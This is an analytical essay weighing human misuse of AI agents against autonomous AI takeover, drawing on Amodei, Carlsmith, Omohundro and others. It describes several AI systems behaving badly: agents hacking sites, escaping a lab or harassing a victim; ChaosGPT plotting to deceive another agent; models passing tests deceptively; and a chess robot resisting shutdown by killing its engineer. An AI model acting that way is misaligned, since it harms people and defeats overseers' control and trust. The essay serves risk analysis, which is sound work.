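# Human misuse of AI agents or autonomous AI takeover: which is the likelier route to catastrophe, and which would come first

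## What is being compared: misuse, agent accidents and AI takeover

According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), two scenarios are the main focus of current debate and motivate most work on artificial intelligence (AI) as a threat to humanity's future. In one, people use AI systems to cause harm on a scale they could not reach alone, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. In the other, AI systems act on aims that no human gave them and take control away from people.

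Misuse and AI takeover call for different precautions. A company can check its customers' identities and train its models to refuse requests for weapons, but neither measure does much to stop a system that misbehaves while working for a well-meaning customer. So it matters which danger is more likely and which would come first, and researchers disagree about both. Some of that disagreement comes from imprecise terms. "Misuse", "accident" and "loss of control" overlap, and "catastrophe" can mean fifty deaths or human extinction.

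### Agents and scaffolds

Today's AI agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. In a simple chatbot, the user types a question, the model produces an answer, and nothing more happens until the user types again.

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to take many steps towards a goal somebody has set for it. A tool is any function the model can call, such as one that searches the web, accesses an email account, runs code or transfers money. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents more briefly as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

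The software that runs the loop is called the agent scaffold. It gives the model its goal, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, returns the results and keeps notes. It also compensates for the model's limited context window, the amount of text the model can read at once, which is too small for a long job. VentureBeat, a technology news site, quotes Anthropic's engineers: each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the scaffold a "harness" and points out that every harness rests on assumptions about what the model cannot do by itself, which become outdated as models improve.

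Suppose a user wants a second-hand upright piano for under €800, delivered by the end of the month. A chatbot will give sensible advice about soundboards and removal firms, but the user has to do all the work. Now suppose the user gives the same request to an agent with a web browser, an email account and a folder for notes.

On Monday the scaffold sends the model the request and a list of its tools. The model writes a short plan to search the listings, rule out anything too far away, write to sellers and get delivery quotes. Then it writes a command to search a marketplace site, which the scaffold runs, putting the results into the context window. The model picks five pianos and drafts an email to each seller, and the scaffold sends them. Before the session ends, the model saves a note to the folder that it has contacted five sellers and that one piano is on a third floor with no lift, along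 with a reminder to check the inbox the next day.

On Tuesday a timer starts a new session. The model retains nothing from Monday, but the scaffold supplies the goal and the note, so it can resume the work. Two sellers have replied, and one piano is no longer available. The first removal firm quotes €400, which is over budget, so the model looks for another. After most of a week of this, the agent has a piano, a van and a date by Friday. It then asks the user to approve the payment, or makes the payment if the user has given it a card and permission to use it.

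The persistence in this story comes from a timer and a text file. It doesn't require the model to want a piano or to want to keep running. Anthropic's guide describes a real case, just as harmless, in which Claude plays the video game Pokémon. The model keeps running tallies and maps in its notes, and after each reset of its context window it reads them and continues in-game training sessions that last for hours.

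An agent carries out a task for the user, while a chatbot only gives an answer. A chatbot's bad advice causes no damage until a person acts on it, and a person without the time, nerve or skill will often stop there. When an agent runs into an obstacle, it tries another way, perhaps while the user is asleep. It could use the same process to attack a hospital's computer network as to run an errand involving a piano.

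Agents act on the outside world more than they used to. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something in the outside world. The last group grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from download counts and could not see whether anyone ran the tools, so the trend is more reliable than the exact shares. Most of the tools in this group do medium-stakes tasks such as editing files, though some move money.

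### Who wanted the harm, and who was running the agent

Misuse means that a person deliberately directs an AI system to do harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, adds the condition that the harm goes against the developer's intent, which excludes a developer who builds a harmful system on purpose.

The argument about misuse centres on non-expert users, who lack the skill that a harmful task would demand without AI. A trained virologist was already dangerous before AI, so the worry is how much AI helps everybody else. This help is called uplift, and it means the increase in a person's chance of completing a task with AI, compared with the same person without it. Researchers try to measure it with what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an uplift study, which compares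 people who have a model with a baseline, such as people who have only the internet. Companies rely on safeguards to stop or detect misuse, including refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring. Many of these do not work for an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and alter its files. A person running the files at home, for example, has no account for a company to check.

In an agent accident, an agent does harm that the person running it did not want. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives a mild hypothetical in which a user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Real accidents have been more harmful, and Stein mentions agents that deleted live databases.

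Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend. It is a possible cause of harm, and the harm could range from wasted time to the end of civilisation. Shah and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for harm that a system knowingly does against its developer's intent. They call the harm a "mistake" if the system did not know what would follow, as when an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. They concede that their sense of "knowing" is very broad and includes biases that a model has learned without anything like deliberation. An agent accident can come from misalignment or from a mistake, and it may be hard to tell which from the outside.

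AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. A rogue deployment, in which AI agents run without the knowledge or control of the organisation responsible for them, falls well short of that. It could last twenty minutes before an engineer shuts it down. Bengio and colleagues define a "loss of control scenario", which falls between the two, as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it.

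Most cases can be sorted by asking whether any human wanted the harm and who was running the agent, meaning who could direct and stop it.

| | Somebody was running the agent | Nobody was running the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **A human wanted the harm** | Misuse | A criminal's agent that carries on after its owner has lost control of it |
| **No human wanted the harm** | Agent accident | Rogue deployment and, at the extreme, AI takeover |

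The second question has several possible answers. Shavit and colleagues distinguish the developer, who makes the model, the deployer, who builds and operates the system around it, and the user, who starts a particular agent and gives it a goal. The developer might have prevented the trip to Japan with a more reliable model, the deployer by requiring approval for purchases, and the user by withholding the credit card. For the sorting, it is enough that at least one of them could still direct the agent and stop it.

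Some cases are hard to place in the table. One is an obedient agent whose owner tells it to make him ruler of his country. The attempt is misuse, whatever its scale, because the owner wants the harm and is running the agent. If it succeeds, the result is a human seizure of power when the agent hands control to him, but an AI takeover that began as misuse when he can no longer overrule the agent or switch it off.

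That owner is a private person, and the comparison between misuse and takeover concerns individuals like him and small groups. States and companies could also use AI to seize or entrench power, which Martin discusses under the heading of totalitarianism in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could also lose their influence slowly, without an attack or a coup, as AI takes over the work that now obliges economies and governments to serve them.

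Cases in which an agent pursues a harmless request by illegal means are easier to classify. In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent to book a flight, and the agent hacks the airline's website to get round a restriction. They compare such agents to the genies of folklore, who grant the wish as spoken and ignore what the wisher meant. This is an agent accident because the user running the agent did not want a crime, although it looks exactly like misuse to the airline. Schneier and Raghavan point out that such accidents are hard to prevent because a filter that looks for bad instructions will find none.

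The criminal's runaway agent is harder to classify. Suppose a man uses an agent to extort money from hospitals. The agent copies itself to servers he doesn't know about, and the extortion continues after the police arrest him. While the agent keeps to extorting hospitals, it does harm that a human wanted, though nobody is running it any more. If it turns to sabotage he never intended, the case moves down the right-hand column and becomes a rogue deployment with no human author. Both descriptions probably apply, one after the other. A regulator would examine the criminal's access to the model to learn what would have prevented the first ransom note, and the agent's ability to copy itself to learn why the attacks continued after the arrest.

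Shah and colleagues describe a mixed case in the other direction, in which a misaligned AI system recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. They explicitly decline to call their risk areas a classification, since the areas overlap and leave gaps. They group risks by the kind of precaution that would help, and they expect mixed cases to need precautions of each kind. The table seems best read the same way.

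### A matter of degree

The table's lines are also blurrier than its boxes suggest. Imagine four systems a few years from now.

An investment firm adapts a model for trading, tells it to use only the money in its account, and gives it access to the firm's data. The model learns to profit by trading ahead of the firm's own customers, and no reviewer notices.

Suppose a gang asks an AI agent for a plan to blackmail a government into freeing a prisoner, and tells it to keep the project secret. The agent proposes kidnapping an official and tests the plan with a rehearsal, in which contractors lock a stranger in a rented room. The contractors believe they are helping with a birthday surprise. The gang then backs out and wipes the agent's machine, and never learns about the stranger.

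Safety testers at an AI laboratory ask a partly trained model to build an autonomous version of itself. The model does so and gets a copy out of the laboratory. The copy then starts to hide and gather resources.

In the last case, a system's makers tell it to choose its own goals. They receive generous dividends and ask few questions while it acquires nearly all the world's capital through intermediaries.

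All four systems are doing something that a human asked for, and none spontaneously turns against its owners. They differ in how much of the path from the request to the harm a human planned. The trading model causes an agent accident, to which the firm's lax supervision contributed. The gang's rehearsal is an accident within misuse, because the gang wanted a kidnapping but not the one that occurred. The laboratory's model becomes a rogue deployment by carrying out its instructions. The fourth system ends in takeover, although its makers would have said that they were still in charge.

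Shavit and colleagues also treat being an agent as a matter of degree, with no clear line between agents and other AI systems. The degree depends on how hard the system's goals are, how complex its surroundings are, how well it copes with surprises, and how little supervision it needs. A system can score high on one of these and low on another. Any count of misuse cases or takeover attempts therefore depends partly on where the person counting draws the lines, and two careful people could classify the gang's rehearsal differently.

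### How much harm makes a catastrophe

The lowest of three thresholds in common use is a legal one, set by SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that California enacted in September 2025. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will play a substantial part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The synopsis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) leaves out serious injuries, which is a large difference because many attacks and industrial accidents injure far more people than they kill. Under the committee's fuller summary, a fall in a company's share price does not count as lost property.

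The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The law therefore covers both misuse and loss of control, but its definition fits the everyday categories poorly. Read literally, it leaves out a hacker who steers an agent through a billion-dollar break-in and approves every step, because a human oversaw the attack. It also covers only "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it would exclude an equally deadly incident involving a smaller open-weight model.

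A global catastrophe is several orders of magnitude larger, and no legislature has set a threshold for it. Cut-offs in the research literature range from around ten million deaths to the death of a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people. Anyone who gives a probability for a "global catastrophe" has to say which cut-off they mean.

The highest threshold is human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Martin uses the usual term, existential catastrophe, for a situation in which humanity irreversibly loses its long-term potential. People could survive such a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues count humans as disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, so even a comfortable population of billions would qualify if that condition were permanent. A successful AI takeover meets this threshold almost by definition, while misuse by an individual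 would have to kill nearly everyone or damage civilisation beyond repair. The choice of threshold can therefore strongly affect which danger looks likelier.

### Likelier, earlier, worse

Asking which danger is greater combines three questions: which is more probable over a stated period, which would happen first, and which would do more harm if it happened.

The likelier catastrophe can be less likely to come first, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there is a 30% chance that in the next five years somebody uses an AI agent to kill several hundred people, after which better vaccines and software close that route for good. Suppose also that AI systems are not capable enough to take over in those five years, but that takeover has a 40% chance of happening in the following twenty, whether or not the attack took place. Over the whole twenty-five years, takeover is likelier, by 40% to 30%,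 and it is also far worse. But misuse is more likely to be the first catastrophe. It comes first whenever it happens, which is 30% of the time, while takeover comes first only if there was no attack beforehand, which gives it a 28% chance (70% of 40%). An attack in year three would therefore be excellent evidence about which danger came first, but almost no evidence about which was likelier over the full period.

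Martin separated likelihood from severity in the same way when scoring a range of AI disasters caused by human decisions. Each disaster got one score from 1 to 10 for how likely it was and a second for how likely it was, once under way, to become an existential catastrophe. Scenarios in which AI gradually makes civilisation more fragile were the most plausible group and the least severe. Wars involving AI were less plausible and more severe. Martin says the scores rest on intuition and judgement, so the particular rankings deserve little weight, but a single score for "risk" would have hidden that the most likely group was also the least severe.

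## The case that people running agents are the likelier danger

The case for ranking misuse above takeover rests on five claims:

1. Helping a person do great harm takes less capability than overpowering humanity.
2. Misuse doesn't depend on a hidden or mistaken goal in the machine, because a human supplies the aim.
3. Many people have access to agents, so even a very rare motive is enough.
4. A persistent agent can replace skill, patience and accomplices.
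5. Making agents obedient does not remove the danger.

These claims bear on which danger is likelier and which would come first. None of them shows that misuse would do more harm than takeover.

### Less capability is enough

To take over, AI systems would have to defeat every government, army and rival AI system that resisted them, and then keep control, whereas a person who wants to kill a great many people needs to find a gap in the world's defences only once. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, draws a similar contrast between human attackers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). He writes that seizing power takes enough strength to overcome everyone else, but that people with little power can still destroy a great deal if attack is much easier than defence.

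If AI improves in steps, a system that can help somebody do serious harm should exist before one that can take over. This is the main point of *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, which predicts that a very capable but not quite superhuman system will come before artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work), and that people will abuse it straight away. The paper uses image generators as an example. OpenAI had stopped users of DALL-E from making pornography or pictures of famous people. When Stable Diffusion, a freely available rival, came out, people used it to make both, as well as pornography of famous people.

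One commenter on that essay objected that misuse could prevent humanity from ever facing takeover only if the misuse were itself an existential catastrophe, which seemed to require superintelligence. The author replied that if somebody told every new AI release to become superintelligent and then destroy humanity, this would surely succeed at least a little earlier than a system with innocent instructions would go wrong. The commenter agreed that it might, but said the two would come so close together that preventing the deliberate attack would leave hardly any extra time to prevent takeover.

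Both seem right, but about different thresholds. Takeover seems to require far more capability than misuse that kills 50 people, the threshold in California's law, or even a million. But misuse that causes extinction would require nearly as much capability as takeover, because a system that could guide one angry person to kill everybody would have most of the abilities that takeover requires.

Current agents are unreliable, which probably makes misuse even likelier relative to takeover for now. Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that agents are much more capable than they are reliable, and that this currently protects people against a sudden takeover. A takeover would involve a long series of steps with nobody to correct mistakes, whereas a criminal can discard an agent's failed attempts and run it again. Skorburg doesn't expect the protection to last.

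### A human supplies the aim

Anyone who predicts takeover has to explain why an AI system would pursue an aim that nobody gave it, but someone who predicts misuse does not. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Polluting the Agentic Commons* (2023) contrasts an AGI that develops harmful goals spontaneously with an obedient one that a human asks to do harm, and points out that the second case "requires many fewer assumptions about arcane results in decision theory". *The Threat Does Not Need to Be Superintelligent* (Lingenfelter, 2026) likewise describes a bad actor who supplies the purpose and uses the model to do more than they could alone.

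The standard example is ChaosGPT. In April 2023 a user of Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent scaffold, told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality, and switched on a "continuous" mode that would keep it running until it finished. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* recounts what happened next. The agent searched Google for the most destructive weapons, found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device tested in 1961, and planned a tweet about it to attract like-minded followers. It then started a second agent to do more research. When the second agent responded that it was focused on peace, ChaosGPT generated a plan to deceive it into ignoring its programming. The plan failed, ChaosGPT went back to searching Google, and the only effect on the outside world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

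The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* concedes that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to operate such weapons, but treats the episode as a warning about individual bad actors. The episode is better evidence about people than about machines, because somebody told an agent to destroy humanity almost as soon as agents became available. It is much less clear whether that person wanted the agent to succeed, since they posted a video of the result and may only have wanted an audience.

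The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that AI becomes an existential danger when a system combines three properties. It outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans towards objectives. And it has a reasonably accurate picture of what it would gain from power over people. But the machine doesn't need all three, because a human can supply the planning and strategic judgement. The people who directed Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, supplied all of its aims and judgement. If AI develops superhuman skill at particular tasks years before it develops good strategic judgement, then during those years a catastrophe could come from humans directing machines but not from machines alone.

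That window may be short, or already closing. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay by a researcher at OpenAI and Harvard, describes an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. The researcher takes the 125-page summary of the model's reasoning as a clear sign that it could conceive and execute a long-term plan. Human direction also has drawbacks for the attacker, since one person can direct only so many systems, and the messages between person and machine leave traces that investigators can look for.

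A more serious objection is that AI may cause harm that no human intended. Schneier (2026), in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, distinguishes people who use AI to hack from AI systems that hack by themselves, without malice, and considers the latter potentially the most destabilising. On this view, an AI system misinterpreting its task is an ordinary fault that will become more common, and predicting it requires no exotic theory.

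The researcher at OpenAI and Harvard replies that the faults of current models are "bounded misalignment", meaning that when a model fails at a task, the failure is still related to the task. The model may follow the letter of an instruction and miss the point, or break obvious rules to finish. It usually doesn't pretend to do the task while working towards an unrelated goal of its own. If so, the unprompted hacking Schneier describes is a reason to expect more agent accidents, but only weak evidence for takeover. The researcher can't rule out that scheming will emerge in more capable models, and thinks that even bounded misalignment could do extreme harm in high-stakes settings such as AI research.

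Counting assumptions is also not enough to show that misuse is likelier. Misuse doesn't require a hostile AI, but it does require someone who wants to cause harm, obtains a capable enough agent and gets past the safeguards. These three ordinary conditions may well be likelier to occur together than a hostile AI is to emerge, but showing that requires estimating the probability of each condition.

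### A rare motive, and the ability to act on it

With misuse, defenders have to worry about everyone who can use a capable model. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, warns that when many people have tools that can be either very beneficial or catastrophically harmful, a single person might be enough to devastate society. That person's motive could be petty. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* imagines culprits including terrorists, a jilted partner seeking revenge, and users of the internet forum 4chan who unleash a hostile AI for a laugh.

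Amodei expects the computers that train an advanced model to be able to run millions of copies of it, so a rare tendency to misbehave would also get millions of chances. But the copies would share the same training, so a developer who found the fault in one could look for it in all of them, whereas nobody can correct every would-be murderer at once.

But access alone rarely leads to attacks. Many millions of people could poison a reservoir or derail a train, and almost nobody tries. Amodei's essay discusses why that has been so and why it might change. He starts from a warning the computer scientist Bill Joy gave 25 years earlier, that new technologies would put extreme destruction within reach of individuals. Large-scale killing requires both the wish and the ability, and Amodei's central claim is that few people have had both. People with the ability may even be less likely to have the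 wish. Somebody able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined temperament and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill hundreds of people but can't make a pathogen.

Amodei lists the exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician, sent bombs and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, who worked in biodefence, appears to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people. None of them used a contagious agent. Aum tried to produce Ebola under a member who had trained in virology at Kyoto University, but failed.

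An AI system that can walk anyone through making a biological weapon would extend that ability beyond experts, who are less likely than other people to want to use it. As a hypothetical example, take a country of 50 million adults in which 5,000 people could make such a weapon unaided. If one in 100,000 of these experts wants to use one, the expected number of people both able and willing is 0.05, or one for every twenty countries of that size. Suppose the wish is ten times as common among everyone else, at one in 10,000. About 5,000 people would then want to use a biological weapon but be unable to make one. If AI gave the ability to one in a hundred of them, about 50 people would be both able and willing, a thousand times as many as before, with no increase in the number who want to use one.

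The same reasoning explains why many terrorists are fairly well educated. When an attack takes great ability, only able people succeed, however many others want to attack. Amodei predicts that if attacks no longer took such ability, more people of low ability would attempt them, as already happens with crimes that take little skill, such as school shootings.

Amodei thinks the best objection, though he has rarely heard it, is that people who want to kill many others might not choose a biological attack even if they could carry one out. Disturbed people are unpredictable, and such an attack might put them off because it could infect the attacker, can't easily single out particular victims and doesn't suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. It would also take months, and few of them have the patience. Amodei adds that the kinds of murder people commit change over time, even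 without a change in technology to explain it. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and then gave way to mass shootings.

He replies that all this is "very flimsy protection to rely on". Fashions can change for no reason, ideological terrorists do put in long and patient effort, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did, and a very rare motive has to occur only once. He thinks attacks probably won't begin as soon as they become possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major one across millions of people and a few years, possibly killing millions.

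The historical part of this argument is persuasive, and Aum is the best example. The prediction also depends on AI supplying the missing ability, which researchers have begun to measure in trials with biology novices. Even if it does, nobody knows how many people want to kill at random on a vast scale, because almost all of the few known cases involve people who were able to try.

### Skill, patience and accomplices

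Amodei compares the help an AI could give someone making a weapon to technical support. A customer with a broken computer doesn't need a course in electronics, only somebody who will stay on the line, hear what went wrong and suggest what to try next. Help with a weapon might continue for weeks or months. According to the claim about persistence, agents also do much of the work themselves. An agent's notes and timers keep it working on a long project after an impulsive person would have lost interest.

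*Polluting the Agentic Commons* describes a hypothetical case in which a rejected man gives a "mal-bot" his former partner's photographs, location, fears and food allergies, and tells it to terrorise her without being caught. The bot phones her and threatens to kill her dog, has food she is allergic to delivered to her home, and applies for credit cards in her name. When she moves, it works out her new address from the background of a photograph. The man eventually regrets it but can't stop the bot, because copies are running on thousands of other people's computers. He supplied only the motive and some personal information, and the bot worked out how to harass her. The harm is far below any threshold of catastrophe, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the scale.

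The need for accomplices may hold attackers back as much as a lack of skill does. A conspiracy needs people who can keep secrets, and any of them might lose heart or go to the police. If an agent does the work of five accomplices, there are five fewer people who might refuse. Amodei makes a related point about dictatorships, which have always needed people to carry out their orders and so have been limited by what those people were willing to do.

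Attackers also don't have to redesign workflows or satisfy regulators before they use AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI will change the economy slowly, because companies take years to reorganise around a new tool. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they concede that this delay doesn't apply to misuse.

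The same two writers also give the main reason for doubt, which is that a biological attack takes much more than information. The attacker has to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and apply tacit knowledge gained through hands-on practice, and software can't do the physical work. The researcher at OpenAI and Harvard makes the same point about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in general, and notes that attacks with them are very rare while cyberattacks are common.

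But physical obstacles vary by type of attack. That researcher thinks information may matter most for biological weapons, because the materials and equipment may be within reach of many potential attackers. Some of the remaining barriers are also lower than they should be. Amodei cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Agents can also order goods and hire people as well as give advice. For now, the claim is strongest for computer crime, which requires no laboratory work and where AI-led attacks have already happened. It is much less certain for harms that kill large numbers of people.

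### Obedient agents

Amodei begins his discussion of destructive misuse by supposing that researchers have solved the problem of AI systems with aims of their own. He likens advanced AI to a country of geniuses, and asks what would follow if the geniuses were entirely obedient and anyone could rent one. They would then be mercenaries, and their perfect obedience would prevent an autonomous takeover but make them more useful to terrorists.

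The obvious answer is to train agents to refuse such customers. *Alignment is not all you need* says that people who work on AI safety commonly assume existing measures can deal with most threats from misuse, so that misalignment is the problem that needs new ideas. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* argues instead that work on misuse would largely take care of misalignment too, because an AI system that wouldn't do harm even on the orders of a cunning adversary would almost certainly not do it by mistake.

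A commenter replied that this gets the dependence backwards. To resist a cunning adversary, the commenter argued, a system must first be safe no matter who commands it, which is the control problem that takeover researchers study, and then somebody has to filter out the people with bad intentions. The commenter's argument is stronger, because developers have to train refusals into a model, and if they can't reliably train in aims, they can't rely on the refusals either.

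Still, although good refusals would require progress on alignment, that progress wouldn't necessarily stop misuse, because users can train the refusals out of an open-weight model. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. The researcher at OpenAI and Harvard therefore treats refusals about dangerous weapons as a way to "buy time" for better physical defences, such as early detection of new viruses and screening of DNA orders.

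Refusal is also in tension with obedience. To refuse a user who lies convincingly, an agent has to judge that user's purposes and sometimes overrule the user. The more freely it does that, the more people depend on its judgement. The same researcher would not want an AI system to have enough autonomy to leak classified documents, even in a good cause, and points out that a model usually has too little information about its situation to determine whether it is taking part in wrongdoing. A short list of absolute prohibitions avoids much of this problem, but a patient user can get around it by breaking a forbidden project into innocent-looking pieces.

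### Takeover as implausible, and takeover as later

The people who make these arguments disagree about how seriously to take the risk of takeover. Carl Franzen, a technology journalist, comes closest to dismissing it. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), he argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that if it did attack, people could fight back with the help of comparably powerful AI systems. He sees a much higher risk in humans who send AI on destructive missions. His second argument is respectable, but the first is weak because plenty of intelligent people have failed to value the lives of others. He also fears oppression and the conduct of governments, so his concerns are only partly about private individuals with agents.

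Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar ranking by a different argument. In "Worry About Misuse of AI, Not Superintelligence", published in *Wired* in December 2024, they used "misuse" broadly enough to include lawyers who trusted a chatbot's invented citations. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They think society can absorb a great deal of misuse if governments invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, and they do not predict a wave of AI-assisted massacres.

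In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects this way of setting priorities. Its researchers dispute that "speculative risk" can be treated as a separate category and given less attention, and that people can keep AI under control without aligning it. The first objection is fair, because a risk that is hard to estimate may still be large. More recently, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) have called for a broad portfolio of defences that includes alignment, with resilience as the central part. They also want evidence on whether AI can speed up its own development, so they do not claim that takeover is impossible.

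In the spring of 2023, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argued in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that power matters more than intelligence, and that power often comes down to access. His example was a single idiot with the nuclear codes, who could destroy the world. He worried about what he called "mediocre AI", unreliable software with millions of users and growing access to other systems, in a world that contains criminals and terrorists. His worry covers accidents as well as misuse. He did not see rapidly self-improving machines as an immediate possibility, but he thought it reasonable to worry about them already. He also objected to ranking the risks, noting that doctors treat sepsis even though it kills fewer people than cancer.

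*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* accepts that takeover is a real danger but argues that humanity may not survive long enough to face it. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, had put the chance of extinction or a drastically diminished future through loss of control at 15% if AGI is developed by 2070. The paper objects that this figure implicitly assumes humanity first survives the deliberate abuse of weaker systems, and it puts the risk well below 5% once that is taken into account. Misuse might destroy civilisation first, or the fight against misuse might solve much of the alignment problem or slow AI research enough to delay AGI past 2070. Together, these three possibilities would have to remove more than two-thirds of the risk to bring 15% below 5%, and the paper gives no estimate for any of them.

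*Polluting the Agentic Commons* discusses mal-bots, but it allows that the real existential risk may lie with AI systems that develop harmful goals by themselves. It recommends starting from misuse mainly because people find misuse easier to picture. Someone who thought takeover was a much more likely catastrophe could still follow this advice, since it is about persuasion.

Amodei's argument about motive and ability is the best one this camp has, but he doesn't belong to it. He rejects the idea that AI systems will inevitably seek power, or even that first principles make it probable, but he calls misalignment a real risk with a measurable probability. He is probably much more worried about governments and other large actors using AI to seize power than about individuals using it to kill. According to Franzen, Amodei warned in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet within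 six to twelve months.

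## The case that autonomous takeover is the likelier danger

People who rank takeover above misuse usually accept that criminals will use AI agents, but they expect the greater danger to come from agents doing ordinary work for respectable employers. They reason that few people want to commit mass murder, while a fault in a popular model's aims would be present in every running copy.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the fullest version of the argument. It has six premises about the years up to 2070, each assuming the ones before it. First, it becomes possible and affordable to build systems with the three properties described earlier: skill at tasks that confer power, the ability to plan, and an accurate picture of what power over people would bring. Second, companies and governments have strong reasons to build and use such systems. Third, building one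 that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that merely looks good enough to deploy. Fourth, some of the deployed systems do seek power, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth, their gains add up until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Sixth, that loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the chance of all this at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. Unlike some older versions of the argument, his doesn't assume that AI improves overnight or that a single system comes to dominate the world. Few people now dispute that companies will build capable agents and give them long tasks, because companies already do. People still disagree about whether training gives agents the aims their developers intended, whether a wrong aim leads an agent to seek power, and whether people could stop it.

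### What training leaves open

Developers train a modern AI model by setting it tasks, scoring the results and adjusting its weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. They don't write an aim into the model, and several different aims can produce the same scores. In Carlsmith's example, a developer penalises a model whenever they catch it lying. The model may become honest, or it may learn to tell only the lies that the developer can't detect.

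Carlsmith worries about AI systems that are extremely useful and behave well in every test. He accepts that companies won't knowingly deploy one that is obviously useless or disobedient. As an analogy, he imagines that scientists engineer chimpanzees smarter than humans and reward them with food and entertainment for designing vaccines and military strategies. The chimpanzees do excellent work in the laboratory, but they don't care about people and would seize power if it got them more food. When a pandemic starts, or a competitor pulls ahead with chimpanzee help, it becomes very hard to keep them locked up.

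Testing may also become less informative as systems improve. A system that understands its situation can work out what the testers hope to see. If its aims extend beyond the test, behaving well until release serves those aims, whatever they are.

This shows that developers could be fooled, but not how often training produces a bad aim. The researcher at OpenAI and Harvard who calls today's faults "bounded misalignment" thinks current models seldom pursue unrelated goals of their own. Carlsmith's premise concerns more capable systems, for which there is less evidence either way.

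### Why many aims lead to power

An AI system can have a wrong aim without threatening humanity. Carlsmith describes a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, during certain storms, sends power to only one of them. People might die, but the system isn't trying to gain control of anything or to stop engineers from correcting it.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that links wrong aims to takeover. Very different aims call for many of the same means, so a capable system might pursue those means almost regardless of its aim. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) called the resulting tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them.

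Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so plans that keep it plugged in score higher, even if it has no fear of death. If the robot expects a particular engineer to keep reaching for the plug, killing the engineer scores higher still, even if the robot feels no hatred, because its goal gives murder no negative weight. The robot would also resist an engineer who tried to make it value draughts, because it would then play less chess. More computing power would improve its game and money would pay for tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

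The logic is simple enough for a nine-year-old nephew to explain to friends, according to Omohundro (2016) in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. But it assumes a machine that compares all its options by how many chess wins each would produce.

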